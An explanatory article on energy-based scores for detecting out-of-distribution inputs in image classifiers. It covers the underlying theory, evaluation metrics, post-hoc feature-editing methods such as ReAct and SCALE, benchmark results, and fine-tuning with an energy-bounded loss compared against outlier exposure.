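# Energy-based discriminators for out-of-distribution and shifted inputs

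## What is an energy score, and what is a shifted input?

An energy-based discriminator is a machine-learning model, usually a neural network, that maps each input to a single number called its energy. Inputs that resemble the training data should get low energy, and all other inputs should get high energy. A system can then decline to act on an input whose energy is too high. Some researchers also hope that a network that has learned what its inputs normally look like will make fewer mistakes when the inputs change, for instance when a camera system trained only on daytime images is used at night. Detecting unusual inputs can work even if the network makes just as many mistakes on them, so the two abilities need separate terms.

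### From logits to energy

Most of the models in question are classifiers. An image classifier takes in pixels and puts out one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

p(y | x) = exp(f_y(x)) / Σ_k exp(f_k(x))

Here x is the image and f_y(x) is the classifier's logit for class y. The classifier predicts the class with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence. Ordinary training adjusts the network until the correct label of each training image gets a probability close to 1.

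Softmax discards the overall level of the logits and keeps only the differences between them. Adding 100 to every logit, for example, multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax fraction by the same factor, so the probabilities don't change. The energy score measures that overall level.

The word "energy" comes from physics. LeCun, Chopra and colleagues (2006), in *A Tutorial on Energy-Based Learning*, use it for a measure of compatibility, with small values for things that go well together. An energy-based model (EBM) converts such a measure into a probability density, using what physicists call the Gibbs distribution:

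p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z, where Z = ∫ exp(−E(x)) dx

The exponential makes every value positive, and dividing by Z, the partition function, makes the total come to 1. Z is hard to compute because it sums over every possible input. For example, CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of 60,000 colour images in ten classes such as airplane, cat and truck, which Krizhevsky, in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, divides into 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Each image is only 32 pixels square, but that makes 3,072 numbers with 256 possible values each, or roughly 10^7,398 possible images. For a neural network's energy, no formula gives Z without going through them all.

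Z is the same for every input, so it cancels when we compare two of them: log p(a) − log p(b) = E(b) − E(a). We can therefore tell which of two images is more typical under the model without computing Z.

Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier Is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, showed how to get such an energy out of a classifier that already exists. Start by treating each logit as the negative energy of an image paired with a label, E(x, y) = −f_y(x). The Gibbs formula then gives a joint density, p(x, y) = exp(f_y(x)) / Z. Summing over the labels leaves a density for the image alone, p(x) = Σ_y exp(f_y(x)) / Z. Set this equal to exp(−E(x)) / Z and the energy falls out:

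E(x) = −log Σ_y exp(f_y(x))

Dividing p(x, y) by p(x) cancels Z and returns the usual softmax, so the reinterpretation leaves the classifier's predictions exactly as they were. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, named this quantity the energy score and used it to pick out unfamiliar inputs. (Their general formula has a temperature T, −T log Σ exp(f/T), which reduces to the one above at T = 1. They also give the name "partition function" to the sum over labels. That sum has ten terms for CIFAR-10 and takes one line of code, unlike Z.)

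Two images can get the same softmax confidence but very different energies. Suppose one image gets the logits (11, 3, 2) and another gets (5, −3, −4). In both cases the top logit exceeds the others by 8 and 9, so the top softmax probability is 1 / (1 + e^−8 + e^−9), or about 0.9995. But the energy is about −11.0 for the first image and −5.0 for the second. Liu and colleagues show a similar pair from a real classifier trained on CIFAR-10. It gave a CIFAR-10 image a confidence of 1.0 and a photograph of a house number, which belongs to none of its classes, a confidence of 0.99. Their energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

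Training an ordinary classifier does not justify reading its energies as densities. Under that reading, the image with energy −11 would be e^6, or about 400, times as probable as the one with energy −5. But the training loss depends only on the softmax probabilities, so adding a different constant to each training image's logits would change the energies without changing the loss. The level of the logits may still carry information about familiarity, but the loss does not require it to.

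### Energy functions before classifiers

Machine learning researchers used energy functions long before anyone computed them from a classifier's outputs. In the 1980s, Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski developed the Boltzmann machine, a network of on-off units that assigns an energy to each joint setting of the units. The partition function, Z, made it difficult to train from the start. Later researchers trained a simpler version, the restricted Boltzmann machine, by using samples from the model to estimate how to change the weights without computing Z.

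In a 2006 tutorial, LeCun and colleagues instead asked whether Z is needed at all. To steer a robot, a model only has to give the correct action the lowest energy, and how much higher the others are doesn't matter. They wrote that probabilistic modelling "should be avoided when the application does not require it". Their slides for the tutorial explain why normalising is difficult: "There are too many bad answers!" The tutorial already describes detection in the modern way, as comparing an energy with a threshold. It also notes that without normalisation, energies come in arbitrary units. An energy of −7 may be typical of familiar images for one network and suggest an unfamiliar input for another, so every network needs its own threshold.

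Ten years later the idea merged with generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator network produces fake images and a discriminator network learns to tell them from real ones. The original discriminator puts out a probability. Zhao, Mathieu and LeCun (2016), in *Energy-based Generative Adversarial Networks*, replaced it with an energy function D. For a real image x and a fake G(z), made by the generator from random numbers z, the discriminator minimises

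D(x) + max(0, m − D(G(z)))

while the generator minimises D(G(z)). The first term pushes the energy of real images down. The second pushes the energy of fakes up, but only as far as the margin m: with m = 10, a fake at energy 4 costs the discriminator 6, and a fake at energy 12 costs it nothing. In their experiments D was an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it, and the energy was the reconstruction error.

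This is an early form of contrastive training, in which the generator supplies the negative examples. It could also help a classifier. Zhao and colleagues built an existing classifier of handwritten digits into the framework and trained it with only 100 labels. Its error on test digits of the same kind as the training digits fell from 1.36% to 1.04%.

The energy-based GAN has a weakness as an outlier detector, which Zhao and colleagues proved themselves. At equilibrium, the generated samples match the data and the energy is the same constant almost everywhere. A footnote makes an exception for regions where real data never occur, in which the energy may take any value between 0 and the margin m. Many outliers lie in those regions, so even a perfectly trained discriminator of this type is not guaranteed to give outliers higher energy than real data. In the digit experiment, Zhao and colleagues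 shrank the margin towards zero during training to prevent harm from the energy becoming flat. *Calibrating Energy-based Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) confirmed the problem and changed the game so that the discriminator stays informative at the optimum. In *Deep Directed Generative Models with Energy-Based Probability Estimation* (2016), the energy function has to separate the training data from any generator, including ones no longer in use, so it converges without becoming flat.

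### Two kinds of shift, two jobs

An input is in-distribution if it comes from the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different one. The OOD definition covers two different situations. A classifier might, for example, be trained on daytime photographs of cars and trucks.

Suppose a classifier is trained on daylight photos, and its classes include cars but not bicycles. A photo of a car at night is an example of covariate shift, because the pixels look different but the correct label is still available. In the notation of *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026), p(x) changes while p(y | x) stays the same. A photo of a bicycle in daylight is an example of semantic shift, because the light and camera are familiar but none of the available labels is correct. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution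 Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two shifts as separate axes, and an input can move along both at once, as a photo of a bicycle at night does.

The best response also differs. The model should flag the bicycle, since any label would be wrong, but ideally it should still label the car at night "car". Research has largely divided along this line. According to *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), researchers mostly use covariate shift to test generalisation, while most detection tasks focus on semantic shift. Accuracy on a whole new domain, with no data from that domain in training, is called domain generalisation.

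Researchers disagree about whether a detector should flag a shifted picture of a known class. Anthony and colleagues trained classifiers to sort skin lesions into benign and malignant, using only images without ink marks, and then counted images with ink on the skin as outliers to catch. The lesions still had a correct label, but the marks made the classifiers less reliable. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) instead counts it as an error when a detector rejects a picture of a known class because it looks unfamiliar. Both positions seem reasonable, and the better choice probably depends on whether the classifier still labels such pictures correctly.

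Flagging an input and classifying it correctly are also mathematically separate. Adding a constant to all the logits of an image lowers its energy by exactly that amount but does not change the predicted class. A network can therefore become much better at flagging inputs without classifying any more night-time cars correctly, or it can learn to recognise cars at night and still give bicycles low energy. Good detection results are not evidence of better generalisation, which has to be measured separately.

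### Measuring each job

The detection literature mostly uses two metrics, FPR95 and AUROC. FPR95 is the share of outliers accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar inputs, so lower is better. If 20 of 100 outliers pass that threshold, FPR95 is 20%. AUROC, which needs no threshold, is the probability that a randomly chosen familiar input scores as more familiar than a randomly chosen outlier, with ties counting half. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5. If three familiar images have energies of −11, −9 and −6 and two outliers have −7 and −4, the familiar image has the lower energy in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

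FPR95 can mean different things in different papers. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (2023) points out that papers disagree on whether familiar inputs or outliers are the "positive" class. When outliers are the positive class, FPR95 is the share of familiar inputs that the detector wrongly flags while it catches 95% of outliers.

CIFAR-10-C is a common test set for classification under covariate shift. It consists of CIFAR-10 test images with 15 kinds of artificial damage (noise, blur, fog, heavy compression and so on), each at five severities. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) released it in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, alongside a larger version built from ImageNet, and asked researchers not to train on either. They also defined the usual summary measure, mean corruption error (mCE). For each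 kind of damage, the model's error rates over the five severities are added up, divided by the same sum for a baseline model and multiplied by 100. The mCE is the average of these scores over all the kinds. If a model's errors under fog are 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30% and the baseline's are twice as high, the model scores 50 on fog. If it scores 90 on blur, its mean over those two is 70.

An mCE therefore means little without its baseline. Hendrycks and Dietterich used AlexNet, an early deep network, while *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) used a more modern WideResNet for CIFAR-10-C. A model can also get a low mCE by being more accurate on undamaged images. On the ImageNet version, the newer ResNet-50 scores 76.7 against AlexNet's 100, but its error on undamaged images is also lower, at 23.9% against 43.5%. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that damage reduces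 accuracy by about as much in the ResNet family as in the AlexNet family.

CIFAR-10-C can also be used to check the arithmetic about energies and labels in practice. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) did this for several methods that improve a trained network's detection scores by altering its internal activations. On average, the methods did not change accuracy on the damaged images.

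A change of medium is a larger shift than blur or fog. *Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2017) introduced PACS, a dataset of 9,991 images in four domains (photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches). The images cover seven classes, such as dog, guitar and house. Researchers usually train a network on three domains and test it on the fourth, so a network might train on photographs, paintings and cartoons of giraffes and then be tested on sketches of them.

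A classifier that errs on shifted inputs does less harm if its confidence drops accordingly. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how closely confidence matches accuracy. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, of which 80 should be correct. ECE is calculated by sorting predictions into bins by confidence and averaging the gaps between each bin's average confidence and its accuracy, weighted by bin size. If a network makes 60 predictions at a confidence of 0.9 and gets 48 (80%) right, and makes 40 at a confidence of 0.6 and gets 24 (60%) right, the gaps are 0.1 and 0, and the ECE is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06. A network can have a low ECE without being accurate. For example, one that gave all ten CIFAR-10 classes a probability of 0.1 for every test image would be right a tenth of the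 time and have an ECE of zero.

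## Why does an ordinary classifier's energy separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs?

Liu and colleagues took classifiers that had finished ordinary training and computed energies without changing any weights. Such a detector needs only a threshold, which can be set without outliers. With 1,000 familiar images, for example, the threshold that accepts 95% of them is about the 950th-lowest energy. The detector rejects any input whose energy is higher.

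The method to beat was a baseline by Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel, which rejects an input when its top softmax probability is low.

### What softmax confidence throws away

Write f_max(x) for the largest logit. The log of the softmax denominator is −E(x), so the log of the top probability is

log max_y p(y | x) = E(x) + f_max(x)

For the two images from the previous section, with logits of (11, 3, 2) and (5, −3, −4), adding the largest logit to the energy gives −0.0005 in both cases, which removes the gap of 6 between their energies. Liu and colleagues argue that this happens with real images too. Familiar images tend to have lower energies and larger top logits, so adding the two cancels much of the difference a detector could have used.

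The term left after the cancellation, u(x) = −log max_y p(y | x), measures how evenly the probability is spread across the classes. It is 0 when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, log K, when all K classes tie. Rearranging the identity gives −E(x) = f_max(x) + u(x). Since u is at most 2.3 for ten classes and 6.9 for a thousand, the energy is mostly the largest logit with its sign flipped. Some detectors use the largest logit instead of the energy.

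*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (2025) points out that the two scores treat u in opposite ways. Competition between classes makes an input look less familiar under softmax confidence but more familiar under the energy score. An image with logits (5, 5, 5) has a confidence of only 1/3, but its energy is −6.1, lower than the −5.0 of an image with logits (5, −3, −4). The energy score therefore rates a three-way tie as more familiar than a clear win with the same top logit. Whether this is a flaw in practice depends on the network. In the same paper's comparison, softmax confidence did best on a ResNet-50d, energy on a MobileNetV3, and the largest logit on a Swin Transformer.

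### Results on small images

Liu and colleagues used WideResNets, a common type of image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10 or on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. They tested the models on six sets of outliers: surface textures, house numbers (SVHN) and four sets of scenes (Places365, iSUN and two versions of LSUN). The table shows how the results changed when they replaced softmax confidence with energy. AUROC is given as a percentage.

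| Outliers | CIFAR-10, FPR95 | CIFAR-10, AUROC | CIFAR-100, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 59.28 → 52.79 | 88.50 → 85.22 | 83.29 → 79.41 |
| SVHN | 48.49 → 35.59 | 91.89 → 90.96 | 84.59 → 85.82 |
| Places365 | 59.48 → 40.14 | 88.20 → 89.89 | 82.84 → 80.56 |
| LSUN-Crop | 30.80 → 8.26 | 95.65 → 98.35 | 66.54 → 35.32 |
| LSUN-Resize | 52.15 → 27.58 | 91.37 → 94.24 | 82.42 → 79.47 |
| iSUN | 56.03 → 33.68 | 89.83 → 92.62 | 82.80 → 81.04 |
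| Average | 51.04 → 33.01 | 90.90 → 91.88 | 80.41 → 73.60 |

On CIFAR-10, the share of outliers accepted at the 95% threshold (FPR95) fell by 18 points, a large drop for a method that needs no retraining. But average AUROC rose by only about one point, and AUROC fell on Textures and SVHN. The two metrics can disagree because FPR95 describes a single threshold, while AUROC averages over all of them. On Textures, energy accepts fewer outliers at the 95% threshold, so its lower AUROC means it must accept more at some stricter thresholds. Some texture images must therefore have lower energies than many CIFAR-10 images.

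The CIFAR-100 average overstates the typical gain, because LSUN-Crop alone accounts for about three quarters of the improvement. Across the other five sets, FPR95 fell by an average of 1.9 points, though it rose slightly on SVHN. Even with energy, the detector accepted nearly three quarters of all outliers.

When Liu and colleagues used house numbers as the familiar data instead, energy had the lower FPR95 on all six outlier sets, and the average fell from 22.52 to 13.83. They also found that raising the temperature T from 1 to as much as 1,000 made detection worse, so T can stay at 1 and the score needs no tuning.

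In Liu and colleagues' comparison, however, the Mahalanobis score beat energy on some measures. This score measures how far an image's internal features lie from the nearest class average. It had a lower FPR95 on CIFAR-100 (54.04 against 73.60) and a higher AUROC on CIFAR-10 (93.27 against 91.88). Liu and colleagues object that it has settings to tune, sometimes with additional data. A different method, fine-tuning the network on example outliers, gave them much better results than any of these.

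### Is low energy the same as high density?

Liu and colleagues explain these results by saying that energies are "theoretically aligned with the probability density of the inputs". Others have repeated this claim, including *Boosting Out-of-distribution Detection with Typical Features* (2022), which calls the score "provably aligned" with density and builds on it for that reason.

By definition, the Gibbs formula gives inputs with lower energy a higher p(x). But a detector also needs p(x) to resemble the density of the training data. The definition doesn't ensure this, so the resemblance would have to come from training.

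Ordinary training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is −log p(y | x) for the correct label y. Written in energies, this is

−log p(y | x) = E(x, y) − E(x)

Adding the same amount c(x) to all of an image's logits lowers both energies by c(x), so the loss stays the same. *Stabilized training of joint energy-based models and their practical applications* (2023) describes this as an extra degree of freedom, since c(x) can be any function of the image.

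This freedom lets the model have any density q(x). Setting c(x) = E(x) + log q(x) makes the new energy E(x) − c(x) = −log q(x), so the model's density is exactly q. If q is the density of photographs of house numbers, the result is a CIFAR-10 classifier with the same predictions and loss as before, but with its lowest energies on house numbers. Setting c(x) = E(x) instead gives every image an energy of zero, which makes detection impossible. All these classifiers have the same cross-entropy loss, so minimising it can't be what makes energies match the data's density. Grathwohl and colleagues knew about this freedom and used it by adding a separate training objective that depends on p(x).

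Liu and colleagues argue that training lowers E(x) for familiar images overall. The loss lowers E(x, y) for the correct label and raises the energies of the other labels, and E(x) is close to the correct label's energy once the classifier is confident.

I think a version of this holds up, but as a claim about how networks learn rather than about the loss.

A gradient step on the logits raises the correct one by as much as it lowers all the others combined, so their sum stays constant. Suppose a three-class network starts with logits of (0, 0, 0) and training has to raise the correct logit to 8 above one of the others and 9 above the other. With the sum fixed at zero, the logits end up at about (5.7, −2.3, −3.3), with an energy of −5.7. The energy fell because the gaps grew. In a real network all the images share the same weights, so the sum is only approximately constant. Training therefore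 tends to give low energy to images that the network classifies confidently, and this explanation doesn't involve the density of the inputs. Training has no direct effect on the energies of unfamiliar images, because they never appear in it.

Random noise is a good test of whether energy tracks input density, since almost no natural photograph looks like noise. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, trained networks on CIFAR-100 and scored images by their largest logit. With 100 classes, this score is always within 4.6 of the negative energy. Noise was harder to detect than photographs from CIFAR-10, though it should have been far easier if the score tracked density. One network had an AUROC of 77.7 on CIFAR-10 photographs and 73.5 on noise, and a stronger network had 83.2 and 78.9.

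### Where the signal comes from

If energy isn't density, something else must explain why it works as well as it does. Most of the proposed explanations concern the last layer of the network. By that point the network has turned the image into a list of numbers called features, h(x), and each logit is a weighted sum of them plus a constant:

f_k(x) = w_k · h(x) + b_k

Leaving the constants b_k aside, doubling all the features doubles all the logits. For the image with logits (5, −3, −4), this would lower the energy from −5 to −10 but raise the softmax confidence only from 0.9995 to 0.9999999. So if familiar images have larger features, energy will reflect the difference and softmax confidence mostly won't.

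Vaze and colleagues found that familiar images have larger features. They trained a network on six of the CIFAR-10 classes and tracked the average length of the feature vector, called the feature norm, for test images from those six classes and from the other four. The norms started out similar but grew much more for the known classes during training. The researchers' explanation is that when the network already classifies an image correctly, longer features reduce the loss further, but when it is unsure, longer features risk a higher loss, so training favours shorter ones. The network presumably treats images of new classes like those it is unsure about. The feature norm alone, without the logits, worked remarkably well as a detector.

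Park, Chai and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Feature Norm for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, think this account is incomplete. Weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, can make the feature norm shrink during training, yet familiar and unfamiliar images still separate. They prove that, under certain conditions, the sum of the features' absolute values equals the largest logit of a "hidden" classifier, which you get by replacing the network's weights with their signs. The norm would then detect outliers for the same reason that a classifier's largest logit does. But this leaves open why the hidden classifier's logits would be small for outliers, which their guarantee assumes.

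Their experiments are more informative. They trained the same type of network on CIFAR-10 images with several kinds of labels. When every image had the same label, the feature norm did not separate outliers from the training images. With random labels it did, but the separation did not carry over to new CIFAR-10 images. That required classes whose images had something in common. So the signal seems to come from learning to tell images apart, and it extends to new images of the familiar kind only if the network has learned something general about them.

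Feature norms only partly explain the separation. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) reports results on pretrained networks that violate the assumptions of feature-norm detectors, and suggests that these detectors may need specially trained networks. *TriScore* (2026) points to differences between classes as another influence on the energy. Some classes get larger logits than others on familiar data, even when the evidence for them is no stronger. An outlier that resembles one of those classes would get a low energy because of the class's larger logits. *TriScore* proposes subtracting each class's average logit before computing the energy.

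The quality of the classifier may matter more than the choice of score. On TinyImageNet, a reduced version of the ImageNet dataset, Vaze and colleagues raised AUROC from 68.9 to 69.6 by switching from softmax confidence to the largest logit. They then trained the network for longer, with better data augmentation and a few other standard improvements. Accuracy on the known classes rose from 64.3% to 84.2%, and AUROC rose to 83.0.

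### Changing the features before computing the energy

If the signal is in the features, it should be possible to strengthen it there. Several methods do this with a trained network by altering the features or the last layer's weights, recomputing the logits and then computing the energy as usual.

Sun, Guo and Li (2021), in *ReAct*, observed that the features of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet all had about the same average value on familiar images. On outliers the averages varied widely, and a few features had very high values. These high values inflate the logits and make outliers look familiar. ReAct clips every feature at a ceiling c, replacing h with min(h, c). Suppose a class's logit is the sum of three features, which are (0.8, 0.9, 0.7) for a familiar image and (0.1, 0.2, 3.0) for an outlier. The outlier has the larger logit, 3.3 against 2.4. With a ceiling of 1, the familiar image's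 logit stays at 2.4 and the outlier's drops to 1.3.

Sun and colleagues set the ceiling so that 90% of feature values on familiar data fall below it. Clipping at this ceiling reduced average FPR95 across four outlier sets from 58.41 to 31.43 and raised average AUROC from 86.17 to 92.95. With the ceiling at the 65th percentile, however, FPR95 was 74.62, worse than without clipping. Clipping also lowered ImageNet accuracy from 75.08% to 73.75%, although a system can avoid this loss by using the original features to classify the images it accepts. On CIFAR-10, clipping only reduced FPR95 from 35.60 to 32.91.

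Sun and colleagues suspected that batch normalisation causes the spikes on outliers. This step, used in many networks, rescales features using averages from the training data, and those averages are wrong for outliers. When they recomputed the averages on a batch of outliers (plant and animal photographs from iNaturalist), the spikes disappeared and AUROC reached 99.59, compared with 96.22 for ReAct and 89.95 for plain energy. A real detector can't do this, because the outliers would have to be identified in advance. Batch normalisation also can't be the only cause, since networks with two other kinds of normalisation responded abnormally to outliers too, and ReAct also helped there.

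The ReAct paper also demonstrates the freedom in the logits in practice. Adding the same positive constant to every last-layer weight raises all the logits of an image equally, by that constant times the sum of its features, so neither the predictions nor the loss changes. Sun and colleagues report that doing this and then applying ReAct improved detection.

DICE, by Yiyou Sun and Yixuan Li, edits the last-layer weights instead. It keeps those that contribute most to the logits on familiar data and sets the rest to zero, so features that rarely matter for a class no longer add noise to its logit.

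*Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Djurisic, Bozanic and colleagues, 2022) introduced ASH, short for activation shaping. For each image, ASH sets the smallest features to zero and, in its best-known version, scales up the rest. Unlike ReAct, it needs no statistics from the training data. It worked very well, but its inventors did not know why and invited others to explain it.

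Xu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection Enhancement*, took up the invitation by testing the two steps separately. Removing small features made detection worse, and scaling made it better. ASH worked because the second effect outweighed the first. Their own method, SCALE, therefore drops the removal step and multiplies all of an image's features by exp(r), where

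r = (sum of all features) / (sum of the largest 15% of features)

If the largest 15% of an image's features make up half of the total, r is 2 and the multiplier is about 7.4. If they make up 80%, r is 1.25 and the multiplier is about 3.5. Familiar images tend to spread their activity more evenly over the features, so they get the larger multiplier and their energies fall further. This fits the ReAct finding that outliers activate a few features very strongly. Because SCALE multiplies all the features by the same number, it preserves the ranking of the classes, apart from any effect of the constants b_k, and ImageNet accuracy didn't change.

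Xu and colleagues report that a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10 has an average FPR95 of 26.55 with plain energy, 26.45 with ReAct, 20.83 with DICE, 15.05 with ASH and 12.57 with SCALE. The order was the same on CIFAR-100, from 68.45 for plain energy to 38.99 for SCALE. These gains suggest that the original energies were not already good estimates of density, since each method improves the results by distorting those energies.

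### Larger benchmarks and other architectures

Early papers chose their own outlier sets, which made results difficult to compare. OpenOOD v1.5, a benchmark that Jingyang Zhang and colleagues released in 2023, standardises the tests. For ImageNet it separates "near" outliers, whose classes resemble those of ImageNet, from "far" ones such as textures. It also supplies separate outliers for tuning, so that nobody tunes a method on the test set. Xu and colleagues ran these tests with a ResNet-50:

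| Score | Near, FPR95 | Near, AUROC | Far, FPR95 | Far, AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 65.67 | 76.02 | 51.47 | 85.23 | 76.18 |
| Largest logit | 67.82 | 76.46 | 38.20 | 89.58 | 76.18 |
| Energy | 68.56 | 75.89 | 38.40 | 89.47 | 76.18 |
| Energy with ReAct | 66.75 | 77.38 | 26.31 | 93.67 | 75.58 |
| Energy with ASH | 62.03 | 79.63 | 16.86 | 96.47 | 75.51 |
| Energy with SCALE | 59.76 | 81.36 | 16.53 | 96.53 | 76.18 |

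Energy clearly beats softmax confidence on far outliers but is slightly worse on near outliers by both measures. The largest logit does about as well as energy everywhere, as the identity would suggest. SCALE has the best results in both columns, but it still accepts about 60% of near outliers at the standard threshold.

All of these figures come from a single convolutional network with one training recipe. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, varied both. They compared 22 scores on VGG-13, an older convolutional network trained from scratch in three ways, and on vision transformers (ViTs) fine-tuned from pretrained weights. The familiar data came from CIFAR-10, two versions of CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. They sorted the outlier sets into near, middle and far by their distance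 from the familiar data in the feature space of CLIP, a separate image-and-text model. They then used statistical tests to find the group of scores that they could not distinguish from the best.

On VGG-13, energy and the largest logit were the most consistent top performers on near outliers, and energy was still among the best scores at middle distance. Scores based on the geometry of the features did best on far outliers. This looks like the reverse of the ImageNet pattern, where energy had its advantage on far outliers, but the two studies use different data, metrics and definitions of "near".

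On the fine-tuned transformers, energy was not among the main winners at any distance. Most of the best scores there measured how much of an image's features could not be reconstructed from the main directions of variation in the training data. For detecting the classifier's mistakes on familiar images, scores based on softmax probabilities did best on both architectures.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier link these differences to neural collapse, a tendency for each class's features to cluster tightly around their average and for that average to align with the class's weights w_k. The mismatch between the average and the weights was 0.03 to 0.13 on their scale in VGG-13, and 0.85 to 1.27 in the transformers. This alignment may matter for energy because energy is computed from the logits alone. When a familiar image's features point along its class's weights, the largest logit captures most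 of what is distinctive about them. Otherwise, much of the information never reaches the logits, and no function of the logits can recover it. The evidence is a correlation, and they have not yet tested the link by controlling the degree of collapse in training.

They also tried to use a network's degree of collapse alone, without any outliers, to predict which scores would suit it. A predictor fitted to the VGG-13 networks worked well on ResNet-18, another convolutional design, where its shortlists came 55 to 80% closer to the best available score than the strongest single score did. But on ImageNet models and fine-tuned transformers, it did about as well as a random shortlist of the same size.

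## How is the energy gap trained when example outliers are available?

Ordinary training does not constrain the overall level of the logits, so any energy gap between familiar and unfamiliar images is a by-product. Liu and colleagues also proposed training the gap directly. They briefly fine-tune a finished classifier with a new loss, using the original labelled images and a large collection of unlabelled images that stand in for outliers.

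### The energy-bounded loss

The new loss adds two terms to the usual cross-entropy:

loss = cross-entropy + 0.1 × [ mean of max(0, E(x_in) − m_in)² + mean of max(0, m_out − E(x_out))² ]

Here x_in is a familiar image, x_out is an outlier, and m_in and m_out are two fixed energies called margins. The first term penalises familiar images with energies above m_in, and the second penalises outliers with energies below m_out. For CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues set m_in to −23 and m_out to −5. A familiar image at −20 is 3 above its margin and receives a penalty of 9, while an outlier at −9 is 4 below its margin and receives a penalty of 16. A familiar image at −25 or an outlier at −3 receives no penalty. The penalties are multiplied by 0.1.

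The margins require a much wider gap than ordinary training produces. In the earlier pair of real images, the CIFAR-10 image had an energy of −11.19 and the house number −7.11. Their penalties under the new loss would be about 139 and 4.5, respectively. If that pair is typical, fine-tuning begins mostly by lowering the energies of familiar images. In principle, the cross-entropy term doesn't prevent this, since it doesn't depend on the overall level of the logits.

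Liu and colleagues also tried a single margin, with the penalty max(0, E(x_in) − E(x_out) + m). The difference between the two energies could become stable, but the energies themselves did not settle, as expected when the penalty depends only on the difference. Two fixed margins made training more stable.

The main text of the paper seems to have the margins swapped. It lists −3, −5 and −7 as candidates for m_in, and values from −15 to −27 for m_out. Appendix B gives the chosen values as −23 (CIFAR-10) and −27 (CIFAR-100) for m_in, and −5 for m_out on both. *Balanced Energy Regularization Loss for Out-of-distribution Detection* (Choi, Jeong and Choi, 2023) uses the same values as the appendix. The order in the main text would also fail to create a gap, because with m_in at −5 and m_out at −23, an image with an energy of −14 would incur zero loss whether it was familiar or an outlier.

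The procedure takes little compute. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned for ten passes over the training data, with 256 outliers for every 128 familiar images, in about six minutes on one GPU. They took the outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection scraped from the web, and removed the images that also appear in CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100.

### Comparison with outlier exposure

The main alternative is outlier exposure, which Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Dietterich introduced in 2018. It also uses familiar images and outliers in training, but it trains the classifier to spread its probability evenly over the classes for outliers. The penalty for an outlier is the average of −log p(y | x) over all the classes. With ten classes, the penalty is lowest, at 2.30, when each class gets a probability of 0.1. It rises to 4.15 when one class gets 0.91 and the others get 0.01 each. At test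 time, the detector rejects images with low softmax confidence.

Outlier exposure shapes the differences between the logits, while the energy loss also shapes their overall level. For example, ten logits of 0 and ten logits of 10 both give uniform predictions, so their outlier exposure loss is the same. Their energies are −2.3 and −12.3. With m_out at −5, the energy loss is 0 for the first and about 53 for the second.

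Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the same WideResNets with each loss, using the same outliers and training settings. The table gives the FPR95 of each detector.

| Test outliers | CIFAR-10, outlier exposure | CIFAR-10, energy | CIFAR-100, outlier exposure | CIFAR-100, energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 12.94 | 5.34 | 61.11 | 57.01 |
| SVHN | 4.36 | 1.04 | 65.91 | 28.97 |
| Places365 | 19.07 | 9.00 | 57.92 | 51.23 |
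| LSUN-Crop | 2.89 | 1.67 | 21.92 | 16.04 |
| LSUN-Resize | 5.59 | 1.25 | 69.36 | 64.83 |
| iSUN | 6.32 | 1.60 | 72.39 | 67.23 |
| Average | 8.53 | 3.32 | 58.10 | 47.55 |

The energy loss and outlier exposure both did far better on CIFAR-10 than energy without fine-tuning, which accepted 33.01% of outliers there. The energy loss beat outlier exposure on every set. On CIFAR-100, though, more than half of its average advantage came from SVHN, and it was ahead by about 5 points on the other five sets. The Mahalanobis score, which doesn't change the network's weights, did much better than either on three of the CIFAR-100 sets, accepting 39.39% of Textures, 21.23% of LSUN-Resize and 26.10% of iSUN.

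Fine-tuning had little effect on classification. On CIFAR-100, test error rose from 24.04% to 24.30% with outlier exposure and 24.58% with the energy loss. On CIFAR-10, it rose from 5.16% to 5.32% with outlier exposure and fell to 4.87% with the energy loss, although the last figure is 4.98% in the paper's text. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned each model only once, with one random seed, so differences this small could be due to chance. These are errors on ordinary test images, so they don't measure how fine-tuning affects accuracy on shifted ones.

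The comparison may favour energy because both methods started from a trained classifier. Choi and colleagues list results for both methods with fine-tuning and with training from scratch, on versions of CIFAR in which some classes have far fewer images than others. On the CIFAR-10 version, outlier exposure had an FPR95 of 34.65 from scratch and 51.74 with fine-tuning, while the energy loss had 40.88 from scratch and 33.79 with fine-tuning. Energy therefore did better than outlier exposure when both methods fine-tuned, but worse when both trained from scratch. The CIFAR-100 version showed the same reversal.

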